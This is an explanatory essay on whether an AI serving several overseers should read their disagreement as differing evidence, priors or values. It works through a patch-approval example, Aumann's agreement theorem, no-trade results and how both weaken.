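# Should AI systems treat human disagreement as differing priors or as differing values?

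## Three sources of disagreement and why an AI needs to tell them apart

Two people who judge, approve or correct what an AI system does can disagree about what it should do. One might let it delete an old database when the other would not, or rate its answer to a medical question as helpful when the other finds it reckless. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires combine into choices, allows three explanations. The two people may have different information. They may have the same information but have started from different probabilities. Or they may agree on every probability but want different outcomes.

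Since the 1960s, many economists and game theorists have assumed that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, so people disagree only because they have different information or different desires. Whether that assumption is defensible matters to anyone building an AI system that learns from several people, combines their judgements or mediates between them, because the right response to a disagreement depends on its source.

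### One patch, three explanations

Suppose Ann and Ben oversee an AI that has written a patch, a small change to software, and needs their approval to install it. The patch is either sound or faulty. Approving a sound patch is worth 9. Approving a faulty one has a negative value, and Ann and Ben may disagree about how negative. Rejecting the patch is worth 0 either way.

These numbers are utilities. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and a person's values, in this sense, are whatever the utilities represent. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard theory ranks options by expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Ann puts the chance of a fault at 0.1 and the loss from one at 18, so approval is worth this much to her:

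0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 18 = 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3

That beats 0, and she approves.

A figure like 18 reflects how much risk a person will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method, used by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, of finding the gamble that a person considers exactly as good as some sure thing. We can ask Ann how likely a fault would have to be for her to consider approving and rejecting a patch equally good. If she answers "one in three", her loss is 18, because two thirds of 9 equals one third of 18. She approves any patch with a lower chance of a fault.

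Ben wants to reject. His vote alone does not reveal why, and at least three stories fit it.

Perhaps Ben has information that Ann lacks. He began at 0.1 as she did, and he also puts the loss at 18, but he has seen a test result that is nine times likelier if the patch is faulty than if it is sound. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

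odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fault were 1 to 9, and multiplying them by nine makes them even, a probability of 0.5. Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such patches, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, so if the result turns up for 45 faulty patches and 45 sound ones, half of the patches that show it are faulty. Ben's prior, the probability he assigns before taking in a given body of information, is 0.1. Updating it on that information by Bayes' rule gives his posterior, 0.5. Approval is now worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 18 = −4.5 to him.

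Evidence of that strength is realistic. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had AI models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites. At its medium effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, so it was about nine times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one. The ratio is rough because only two correct patches were rejected. Ann's estimate of 0.1 for the chance that the patch is wrong is somewhat low. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stricter tests on patches by leading coding agents that had already passed a standard benchmark, and about one in five were wrong. At 0.2 Ann would still approve, but approval would be worth only 3.6.

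Alternatively, Ben might have no evidence that Ann lacks. He shares her loss of 18 but starts with a prior of 0.5, so approval is again worth −4.5 to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that philosophers disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, roughly one that follows the rules of probability, so they would accept both Ann's 0.1 and Ben's 0.5. Objective Bayesians require more. Many of them accept some version of the Principle of Indifference, a long-disputed rule that spreads probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Ben could cite this rule to defend assigning one half to each of two possibilities.

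The disagreement can also come from values. Ben puts the chance of a fault at 0.1, just as Ann does, but he puts the loss at 162, perhaps because he gets called when the software breaks. Approval is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 162 = 8.1 − 16.2 = −8.1 to him. He would approve only if the chance of a fault were below one in nineteen.

| Why Ben rejects | His prior | His posterior | His loss | Approval is worth to him | A response open to the AI | Result |
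|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.1 | 0.5 | 18 | −4.5 | Show Ann the test result | Both reject |
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | −4.5 | Average the two probabilities | Approve, at +0.9 |
| Values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 162 | −8.1 | Average the two losses | Reject, at −0.9 |

### What the AI would do in each case

If Ben has a test result, the AI should get it from him and show it to Ann. Her probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, approval becomes worth −4.5 to her as well, and both reject the patch without either compromising. If the AI averaged their original probabilities instead, it would get 0.3 and approve a patch that both would reject if Ann knew what Ben knows. Averaging is wrong here because evidence accumulates. If Ann had seen a second, independent result of the same strength, she and Ben would each separately say 0.5, and the average would also be 0.5. But the two results together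 raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

If Ben merely starts at 0.5, the AI has nothing to pass on. It could average, which gives 0.3, and since Ann and Ben share the same utilities the sum is straightforward:

0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 18 = 6.3 − 5.4 = +0.9

The AI therefore approves the patch. This result depends on weighting Ann and Ben equally (it would reverse if Ben had a little over 58 percent of the weight), and averaging is only one of several rules for combining people's views. Mistaking this case for the previous one would be a more serious error. An AI that read Ben's 0.5 as a sign of hidden evidence would move Ann's number to 0.5 too and reject the patch because of a test that nobody ran.

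If Ben fears a fault more than Ann does, the two probabilities already agree and the AI has to do something about the losses. Their average is 90:

0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 90 = 8.1 − 9 = −0.9

It rejects, but that result depends on how Ben's utilities are scaled. A person's utilities have no natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that multiplying them all by any positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If Ben's are divided by nine, a sound patch is worth 1 to him, a faulty one −18 and rejection still 0, and he makes the same choices as before. Averaging these figures with Ann's gives 5 for a sound patch and −18 for a faulty one, so approval comes out at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 18 = +2.7, and the AI now approves. The first calculation relies on the assumption that a sound patch matters equally to both people, and the second on the assumption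 that a faulty one does. Neither person's choices give any reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted that difficulty but still thought different people's utilities could be meaningfully compared. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) held that utilities cannot be added unless they are in the same units, and that finding out whether they are means comparing what people stand to gain or lose. We do this all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Harsanyi expected significant errors in such comparisons from time to time, especially across cultures. An AI that averages Ann's and Ben's losses is making this kind of comparison, and it needs some basis for it beyond their votes.

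More testing can settle what to do even when a dispute is over values. Ann approves the patch when the chance of a fault is below one in three, and the Ben who fears a loss of 162 approves it below one in nineteen. They disagree only when that chance is between roughly 5 and 33 percent. A good enough test would often move the chance out of that range, and the AI could then act with the consent of both, though their values would differ as much as before. So agreement after a test does not prove that the dispute was about information. The AI also cannot tell from Ben's approvals and rejections alone whether he has a pessimistic prior or fears a large loss.

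Ordinary disagreements also mix the sources. Suppose Ben has seen a weaker test result, only three times as likely for a faulty patch as for a sound one, and puts the loss at 54. His posterior probability of a fault is 0.25, so he rejects the patch. When the AI shows Ann the result, she also moves to 0.25, but because she puts the loss at 18, approval is still worth 2.25 to her. Sharing the evidence resolves their disagreement about the probability of a fault and reveals that they also disagree about the loss.

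The example also assumes that Ann and Ben mean the same thing by "faulty", which real reviewers may not. Shen and colleagues had an AI model review 52 of the 55 patches that counted as wrong in their study. For 32, the model judged that the original bug report did not call for the behaviour that the failing test checked. Two reviewers could agree on everything such a patch does and still disagree on whether it is faulty. Their disagreement would be closer to one about standards than one about facts, even though it looks factual.

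### The common prior assumption

The common prior assumption, also called the Harsanyi doctrine, is that people share one prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information differs. It began as a solution to a technical problem. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) wanted to analyse situations such as two firms competing on price when neither knows the other's costs. What the first firm does depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by imagining a lottery that draws all the unknown facts at once from a single probability distribution known to every player. Each player sees only part of the draw and forms beliefs by updating the shared distribution on that part.

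Harsanyi offered this as a default. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* advises using a model with a shared distribution unless there are special reasons not to, and its theory extends to cases where no such distribution exists. The doctrine now named after Harsanyi is usually stated more strongly. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) credits Harsanyi with the view that people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

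The doctrine rules out the second story as a final explanation of Ben's estimate. A prior is always relative to some body of information, and Ben's 0.5 may come from ten years of watching patches fail. If so, it is a posterior based on something Ann does not know, and the AI should try to draw that knowledge out of him even if he cannot produce it as a file. The common prior assumption implies that any such disagreement, traced back far enough, comes from a difference in information. If people can start with different priors, Ann and Ben may still disagree after the AI has asked everything it can. Aumann recognized that trying to reconcile two people's probabilities makes sense if they are in effect exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

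The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists nevertheless accepted utilities as personal but not probabilities.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a separate result that grew out of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955). Under the theorem, when people share the same beliefs, a group choice that respects their unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

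### Where these disagreements reach AI systems

People tell AI systems much of what they want by making comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators mark which of two model outputs they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts these preferences as a single score, and then train the AI to score well. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this pooling assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. That may be roughly right for some disagreements over information, but it is hard to say what the true signal would be when one annotator fears a loss of 18 and another a loss of 162.

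A bare comparison also leaves out the labeller's reason for it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller comparing a risky course of action with a safe one. The choice depends on how well the labeller believes the AI would handle the risk. A labeller who underrates the AI marks the safe course because of that mistaken belief, though the label looks like a preference for caution. An AI that obeys the label then gives up a better result.

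*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who judged the safety of AI in mental health to their different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. This is probably right, but a clinical philosophy includes both beliefs about what helps patients and views about what counts as help, so the finding does not show whether the disagreement comes from differing priors or differing values.

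Ann and Ben's situation, in which people approve or reject what an AI agent proposes, is now routine in software. Agents submit their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to alter a shared body of code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined such requests in popular projects and found visible human participation in about 16 percent of them. The rest had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though maintainers may look without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds over AI-written code than over code by people. These exchanges matter because comments can include reasons that a vote leaves out. For example, "This fails on an empty list" is information that the AI can show to Ann, while "We can't have an outage this week"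 is about the loss.

People also give AI systems joint instructions, as when a team shares one assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a principal, meaning someone on whose behalf the AI acts, and reports tests of 26 language models on conflicting requests. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable. In the mathematical set-up, each user has a level of authority, a private context and a utility function, and the AI maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities within rules about authority and privacy. The weights are inputs, which the tests set by simple rules, such as letting the more senior person prevail. The set-up can therefore represent what Ben alone knows and what he wants, but it has no separate term for a different starting probability. If Ben started at 0.5, it would have to represent him as having either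 more information than Ann or different aims.

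## What a common prior implies: the agreement and no-trade theorems

If Ann and Ben share a prior, any difference between their probabilities comes from what each has seen, so each should treat the other's probability as evidence. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Economists soon extended the reasoning to trade, where it implies that such people have no reason to bet against each other. Both results depend on the exact definition of common knowledge.

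### Information partitions and common knowledge

Suppose a bug is in one of nine files, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. Ann has an error log that narrows the bug down to files 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben has a test that narrows it down to files 1–4, files 5–8 or file 9. Economists call each division an information partition. It splits the possibilities, or states, into cells that do not overlap. A person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states inside that cell apart. If the bug is in file 1, Ann knows only that it is in files 1–3, and Ben knows only that it is in files 1–4.

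A person knows a claim if it is true in every state of the cell they have learned. Ann therefore knows that the bug is not in file 5. She also knows what Ben's test showed, because files 1, 2 and 3 all lie in one of his cells. Ben does not know what Ann's log showed, because he cannot rule out file 4, and if the bug were there, her log would point to files 4–6.

Several people can all know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

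A public remark can have this effect even when everyone already knows its content. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson retells a puzzle about a hundred children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see every forehead but their own. A teacher announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks any child who knows they are muddy to stand up. Every child already knew that somebody was muddy, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. Each round in which nobody stands up then makes it common knowledge that one more child is muddy, until all hundred stand up together.

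Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes a mechanical way to work out what two people commonly know. An ant starts at the true state. It can walk anywhere inside a cell, and at any state it can switch from one person's partition to the other's. A claim is common knowledge if it is true everywhere the ant can go. If the bug is in file 1, the ant can reach files 1–3 through Ann's partition, then file 4 through Ben's, file 6 through Ann's, file 8 through Ben's and file 9 through Ann's. So although Ann and Ben both know that the bug is in one of the first four files, they have no common knowledge about where it is beyond what they started with.

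### Why commonly known probabilities must be equal

Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds however much their information differs.

The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the set of states that the ant can reach. Because the ant can always walk to the far end of a cell, C consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, and equally of whole cells of Ben's. Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is *q*. Then it must be *q* in every one of her cells inside C, since otherwise the ant could reach a state where she would say something else. For each of those cells,

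P(event and cell) = *q* × P(cell)

and adding these up over her cells gives

P(event and C) = *q* × P(C)

If Ben's commonly known probability is *r*, the same addition over his cells gives P(event and C) = *r* × P(C). The left-hand sides are the same number, so *q* = *r*.

We can illustrate the proof by treating C as 1,000 patches and sorting them into boxes by what Ann would observe. If a tenth of the patches in every box are faulty, 100 are faulty in all. We can then sort the same patches again by what Ben would observe. If half of the patches in every box were now faulty, 500 would be faulty in all, which contradicts the first count. The common prior enters the proof as the assumption that both people are counting the same patches. If Ann starts at 0.1 and Ben at 0.5, P stands for a different prior in each person's sum, and no contradiction arises.

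Two people with a common prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the state is 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben cannot rule out state 3. In state 3 Ann could not rule out state 4, and in state 4 Ben would be certain of the event. His 1/3 is therefore known to both of them but is not common knowledge, so the agreement theorem does not apply.

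*Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) collects several extensions of the theorem. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved that people with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event even if only an aggregate of their probabilities, such as the average, is common knowledge. In principle, an AI could bring overseers who share a prior to agreement by repeatedly publishing the average of their probabilities as they revise them, until that average is common knowledge.

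Another extension covers actions, so it applies directly to votes. Suppose two detectives from the same police school work on one murder without sharing clues. If it becomes common knowledge whom each intends to arrest, they intend to arrest the same person. This result requires them to share a rule for turning evidence into decisions, and the rule must be consistent. If it recommends the same act whichever of several mutually exclusive facts a person learns, it must also recommend that act when the person knows only that one of those facts holds. Maximizing expected utility satisfies this condition, but some rules of thumb do not. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum described detectives with three suspects, A, B and C, who arrest nobody until they have cleared one suspect and then choose whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. A detective who has cleared C wants to arrest A. A colleague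 who has cleared nobody can infer from this only that the first detective has cleared either B or C. That doesn't clear either suspect for certain, so the colleague still wants no arrest.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a prior and both maximize expected utility. If it is common knowledge that she will approve the patch and he will reject it, they cannot have the same utilities. An AI that assumed a common prior could therefore attribute a disagreement over votes to a difference in values when the votes are common knowledge. Without that assumption, it could not draw this conclusion from the votes.

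### Talking until the numbers meet

Aumann's theorem applies once people's probabilities are common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach that point by telling each other their probabilities. The example of Ann and Ben's nine files comes from this work, and Liang presents the dialogue with both people speaking at once. Suppose the patch touches files 3 and 4, the bug is actually in file 1, and Ann and Ben want the probability that the bug is in file 3 or 4.

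| Round | Ann announces | Ben announces | What they learn from the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Ben learns that the bug is not in file 4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nothing more |

In the first round, Ann has narrowed the possibilities to files 1–3, one of which counts, so she says 1/3. Ben has narrowed them to files 1–4, two of which count, so he says 1/2. Ben can infer from Ann's answer that her log points to 1–3 or to 4–6, since with 7–9 she would have said 0. Ann can infer from Ben's answer that his test points to 1–4. Both already knew this about each other, so they repeat their answers.

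Ben changes his mind because Ann repeats her 1/3. If her log had pointed to files 4–6, then on hearing his 1/2 she would have put the bug in file 4, the only file in both her cell and his, and her probability would have risen to 1. It stayed at 1/3, so her log must point to files 1–3. Ben drops file 4 and says 1/3 as well. Liang notes that a dialogue of this kind always converges in fewer steps than the two people's total number of cells, which is six here.

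Ben moves the whole distance and Ann does not move at all because each is working out what the other must have seen, not haggling. People who already agree may even move away from their shared number. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Abigail and Benjamin try to tell whether a coin lands heads nine times in ten or tails nine times in ten. The coin is tossed twice, and each sees one toss without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, and both say they are 90 percent sure that the coin favors heads. When Benjamin hears Abigail's answer, he rises to about 94 percent, because she may well have seen a toss that he did not.

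To make such inferences, each person needs a good idea of what the other could have seen. In another of Aumann's examples, two people with no idea how biased a coin is each toss it once. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, both move to 1/2. But three heads and a tail would also have led to 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may still disagree after one exchange and have to keep revising.

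Agreement also does not guarantee that the two have pooled what they know. In the review's simplest case, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the rolls match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and can learn nothing by exchanging more probabilities. If Alice told Bob her roll, he would know whether the rolls matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a technical sense. If the dice are slightly uneven, each person's probability reveals their roll, but only to somebody who can interpret a difference between 16.8 and 17.0 percent. An AI should still ask Ann and Ben what evidence each has seen, even after their probabilities converge.

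The dialogues can also look unreasonable before they reach agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall from their earlier work that two people can each keep repeating a different number for any given number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also prove a stronger result. For any finite list of alternating probabilities, however erratic, there is a set of states, a common prior and a pair of partitions for which two perfectly rational people would say exactly those numbers. The one exception is that if somebody says 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. In a case they construct, both people say 1/4, four times in all, and then both jump to 3/4.

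This means that an AI reading a log of two overseers' estimates can't tell from stubbornness alone whether they share a prior. If Ben says 0.5 in ten successive messages while Ann says 0.1, they could still have a common prior. That may be a strained explanation, since a long standoff would then require intricate partitions that real people are unlikely to have. But the AI can't rule it out from the estimates alone, without some knowledge of what Ann and Ben could have observed.

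### Why a shared prior leaves nothing to bet on

Suppose Ann offers to sell Ben a ticket for 0.3 that pays 1 if the patch is faulty, and assume for now that each wants only to make money on average. If Ben has no evidence and his prior probability of a fault is 0.5, Ann receives 0.3 and expects to pay out 0.1, a gain of 0.2. Ben pays 0.3 and expects to collect 0.5, also a gain of 0.2. They can explain all this to each other and still agree to the trade.

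Now suppose both start at 0.1 and only Ben sees the test result, which raises his probability to 0.5 as before. If he had run the test and not got that result, his probability would have fallen to about 6 percent (55 faulty patches among the 910 in every 1,000 that do not show it). So Ben wants the ticket at 0.3 only if he has seen the result. If Ann knows that he may have run the test, she can work this out, and his agreeing to buy raises her probability to 0.5. She would lose 0.2 on average by selling at 0.3, so she won't sell for less than 0.5, and at that price Ben expects no gain.

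Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the general result in 1982. Suppose that traders share a prior, dislike risk or are indifferent to it, and start from an efficient allocation, meaning that no exchange could benefit one trader without hurting another. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that all are willing to make some trade, nobody can expect to gain from it. The proof uses the same addition as Aumann's. If Ann expects to gain in each of her cells inside C, she expects to gain given C alone, and the same is true of Ben. But then, before either had learned anything, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if C occurred and do nothing otherwise, and both would have expected to gain. That contradicts the assumption that the initial allocation was efficient.

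The ticket shows why the theorem needs a common prior, and the four states from Aumann's example show why it also needs common knowledge. Suppose Ben offers to sell Ann a ticket on the event "1 or 4" for 0.4. She puts the event at 1/2 and he puts it at 1/3, so both expect to gain, and each knows that the other does. But if they have to confirm the deal aloud, it falls through. Ben would refuse to sell in state 4, because he would know that the event had happened. So if Ann had learned 3–4, she would infer from his consent that the state was 3 and refuse to buy. When she still consents, Ben can infer that she learned 1–2. His probability then rises to 1/2, above the price, and he withdraws.

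The theorem assumes an efficient starting point, which means that people have already made all the insurance deals they want. Such deals need no difference in beliefs. Suppose that Ann and Ben both put the chance of a fault at 0.1 and have no private information. Ben gets called out at night if the software breaks, so he may still pay 0.15 for a ticket that compensates him when it does. The theorem also excludes people who enjoy risk, because they might trade just to gamble.

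Milgrom and Stokey assumed somewhat less than a full common prior. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, summarizes their condition as "concordant beliefs", meaning that the traders agree on how likely each piece of private information is in each state that matters to them. Ann and Ben could satisfy this with priors of 0.1 and 0.5. They would make their bet at the outset, as part of reaching an efficient allocation, and a later test result that both interpret the same way would give them no reason to trade again. So different priors explain why people bet, but don't by themselves explain why people keep trading as news comes in.

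People whose priors differ may also not bet. Galanis considers cases in which someone is known to know the answer. If it is common knowledge that Ben can always tell whether a patch is faulty, his offer to buy the ticket reveals the answer, and Ann should refuse to sell, whatever her prior. So an AI that saw two overseers decline to bet on a patch could not conclude that they shared a prior.

### The common prior without an earlier stage

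Several economists found in the 1990s that the converse of the no-betting result also holds. When there are finitely many states, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that each person expects to gain. A bet here is any scheme of payments among the people that adds up to zero in every state. The result requires ruling out every such bet, so the absence of one is only weak evidence of a common prior. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, credits the finding to Morris, to Yossi Feinberg, and to Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring, and adds another version.

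Half of this is easy to prove. If there were a common prior, each person's expected gain, averaged over that prior, would be positive. But the payments cancel out, so these averages must add up to zero, which is a contradiction.

The other half matters more, and it requires more complex bets than a ticket on a single event. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) discusses an example by the economist Faruk Gul that is easily adapted to the patch. Ann knows whether the patch is faulty. Ben does not, and his probability of a fault is either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann does not know which, and she considers the two equally likely whether the patch is faulty or sound. All of this is common knowledge. Aumann's theorem applies only to events for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, and here the only such events are trivial.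 Even so, no common prior can produce these beliefs. Ann thinks Ben's probability is unrelated to whether the patch is faulty, so if Ben shared her prior, his probability could not be 0.4 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

A contract with four different payments brings the conflict out:

| The patch is | Ben's probability of a fault | Ann pays Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.4 | 0 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 0.22 |
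| Sound | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.02 |

If the patch is faulty, Ann expects to pay the average of 0 and 0.22, which is 0.11. If it is sound, she expects to pay the average of 0.20 and 0.02, which is also 0.11. When Ben's probability is 0.4, he expects to receive 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. When it is 0.5, he expects 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12. If Ann sells him the contract for 0.115, each of them expects to gain 0.005 in every state, and both know it.

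Such a contract exists whenever Ann and Ben have no common prior. Ann's present beliefs fix the odds within each of her cells but not how likely the cells themselves are, so the priors that fit her are all the mixtures of what she believes in one cell and what she believes in the other. Ben has a family of priors of the same kind, and a common prior is one that belongs to both families. If the families do not overlap, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat boundary can be drawn between them, and the position of that boundary determines the contract's payments. The contract above is worth 0.11 under every prior that fits Ann and 0.12 under every prior that fits Ben.

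Samet's own test uses repeated averaging. It takes Ann's expectation of a quantity that depends on the state, then Ben's expectation of Ann's expectation, then Ann's expectation of that, and so on. This sequence always converges. Ann and Ben have a common prior exactly when, for every such quantity, the limit is the same whoever goes first. For the contract above, the sequence stays at 0.11 if Ann goes first and at 0.12 if Ben does.

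This helps with an awkward feature of the common prior assumption, which seems to refer to a time before anybody had learned anything. Card players have such a time just before the deal, but Ann and Ben never had the same information while waiting to receive different parts of the rest. Gul and other critics argued that in situations like Ann and Ben's, the states are only a notation for what people now believe about the world and each other, so it is unclear what accepting a "prior" over them would mean.

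Bonanno and Nehring answered that the common prior assumption can be restated using only present beliefs. Accepting it means claiming that Ann and Ben do not "agree to disagree" about the probability of any event or the expected value of any quantity. The prior then summarizes this consistency, and nobody needs ever to have held it. An AI could in principle look for a common prior by asking what Ann and Ben believe today, including what they believe about each other, without reconstructing how they came to believe it. In practice it would need a great many answers, and it couldn't infer beliefs from bets alone, because the bets people accept also depend on what they value.

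The restated assumption requires people's beliefs to be consistent with each other, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Bonanno and Nehring give the example of someone who misspells Harsanyi's name and wrongly believes that everyone, including a game theorist who knows better, commonly accepts the misspelling. A weak version of the common prior condition holds even here, with a "prior" that gives the actual situation a probability of zero. To get the stronger version that many results in game theory require, Bonanno and Nehring had to add that nobody's beliefs are mistaken and that everybody takes this for granted.

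### How the agreement theorem weakens

Aumann stated the theorem for people who have the same prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof also requires four things to be common knowledge between them: which prior they share, that they update by Bayes' rule, that they learn only true things, and that whenever they know something, they know that they know it. Lederman gives examples in which relaxing any one of these assumptions lets people with a common prior disagree openly.

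In one of them, somebody picks a number from 1 to 6. A woman called Evens learns whether it is in 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and a man called Odds learns whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. They consider the probability that the number is even. Evens gives all six numbers the same prior probability, so she always says 1/2. Odds has the same prior if the number is 1, 2 or 3, and he then says 1/3, because only the 2 is even. With that prior he would say 2/3 for 4–6. But suppose that in those states he would have started from another prior, one that makes 5 four times as likely as any other number. He would then say 1/3 there as well. (A state in such a model describes the people as well as the number, so a person's prior can differ from one state to another.)

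When the number is 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior and both follow Bayes' rule, yet it is common knowledge that her probability is 1/2 and his is 1/3. Aumann's addition fails because the ant can reach states in which Odds would have used different weights. In a second example, Leo and Ulrich commonly know that they share a prior, but not which one it is, and they openly hold probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman thinks such uncertainty is reasonable, because the right prior may depend on facts of physics that people do not know, and even people trained alike may be unsure which priors they started with.

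These examples show that a lasting disagreement is weaker evidence of different priors than it seems. Ann and Ben might have the same prior and keep disagreeing because they can't be sure that they share it. They would still agree if they saw the same evidence. If Evens tells Odds that the number is 1 or 2, Odds updates the prior he shares with her and also says 1/2. But if Ben simply starts at 0.5, no evidence that he and Ann could show each other would make them agree. So an AI can learn more about the source of a disagreement by pooling the evidence than by watching two people exchange probabilities.

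Even that check can mislead if people do not follow Bayes' rule. Zimper (2007), in *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree*, models people who slightly distrust their own probabilities and let hope or fear fill the gap when information arrives. Suppose two such people start out identical, with a tenth of their weight on this doubt, split evenly between hope and fear. Both see Ben's test result, after which Bayes' rule would put the chance that the patch is sound at 0.5. By Zimper's formulas, one who updates hopefully ends up at 0.69 and one who updates fearfully at 0.31. These are decision weights, not strict probabilities, because they need not add up to one. Ann and Ben could therefore disagree despite having the same starting point and evidence, and an AI that checked only those two things would wrongly conclude that their priors differed.

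Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and the effect of falling just short of it depends on what counts as "close". Liang describes a game in which a risky action benefits two people only if certain conditions hold and both take it. One of them learns that the conditions hold, and their computers automatically exchange emails, confirmations, and confirmations of the confirmations, any of which may get lost. In equilibrium, both take the safe action however many messages arrive. A long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can therefore lead to quite different behaviour from common knowledge. The long standoffs that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed show that the same is true of beliefs.

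Aumann's theorem is more robust when closeness to common knowledge is measured by probability. Something is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that if people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common *p*-belief, those probabilities can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.95, the limit is 0.1, so small doubts about what others think allow only small disagreements. Later work tightened the bound. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) uses a different measure of closeness to prove a related result for expectations of any quantity as well as probabilities of events.

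Aaronson showed that if two people with a common prior only want their probabilities to come within some tolerance of each other, and accept a small chance of failing, the number of messages they need depends on the tolerance and that chance, not on how much they know. The reason is easiest to see if we score each probability by its squared error, averaged over the shared prior. When Ann announces her probability, Ben can combine it with what he knows, so the average squared error of his new probability is lower than hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two probabilities.

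Suppose that after each announcement there is still at least one chance in ten that the two are more than 0.1 apart. The average squared gap is then at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the error falls by at least that much every time somebody speaks. For an event that either happens or does not, the error starts at no more than 0.25 and cannot go below zero, so this can continue for at most 250 messages. In general, the limit is inversely proportional to the product of the accepted chance of failure and the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples the limit.

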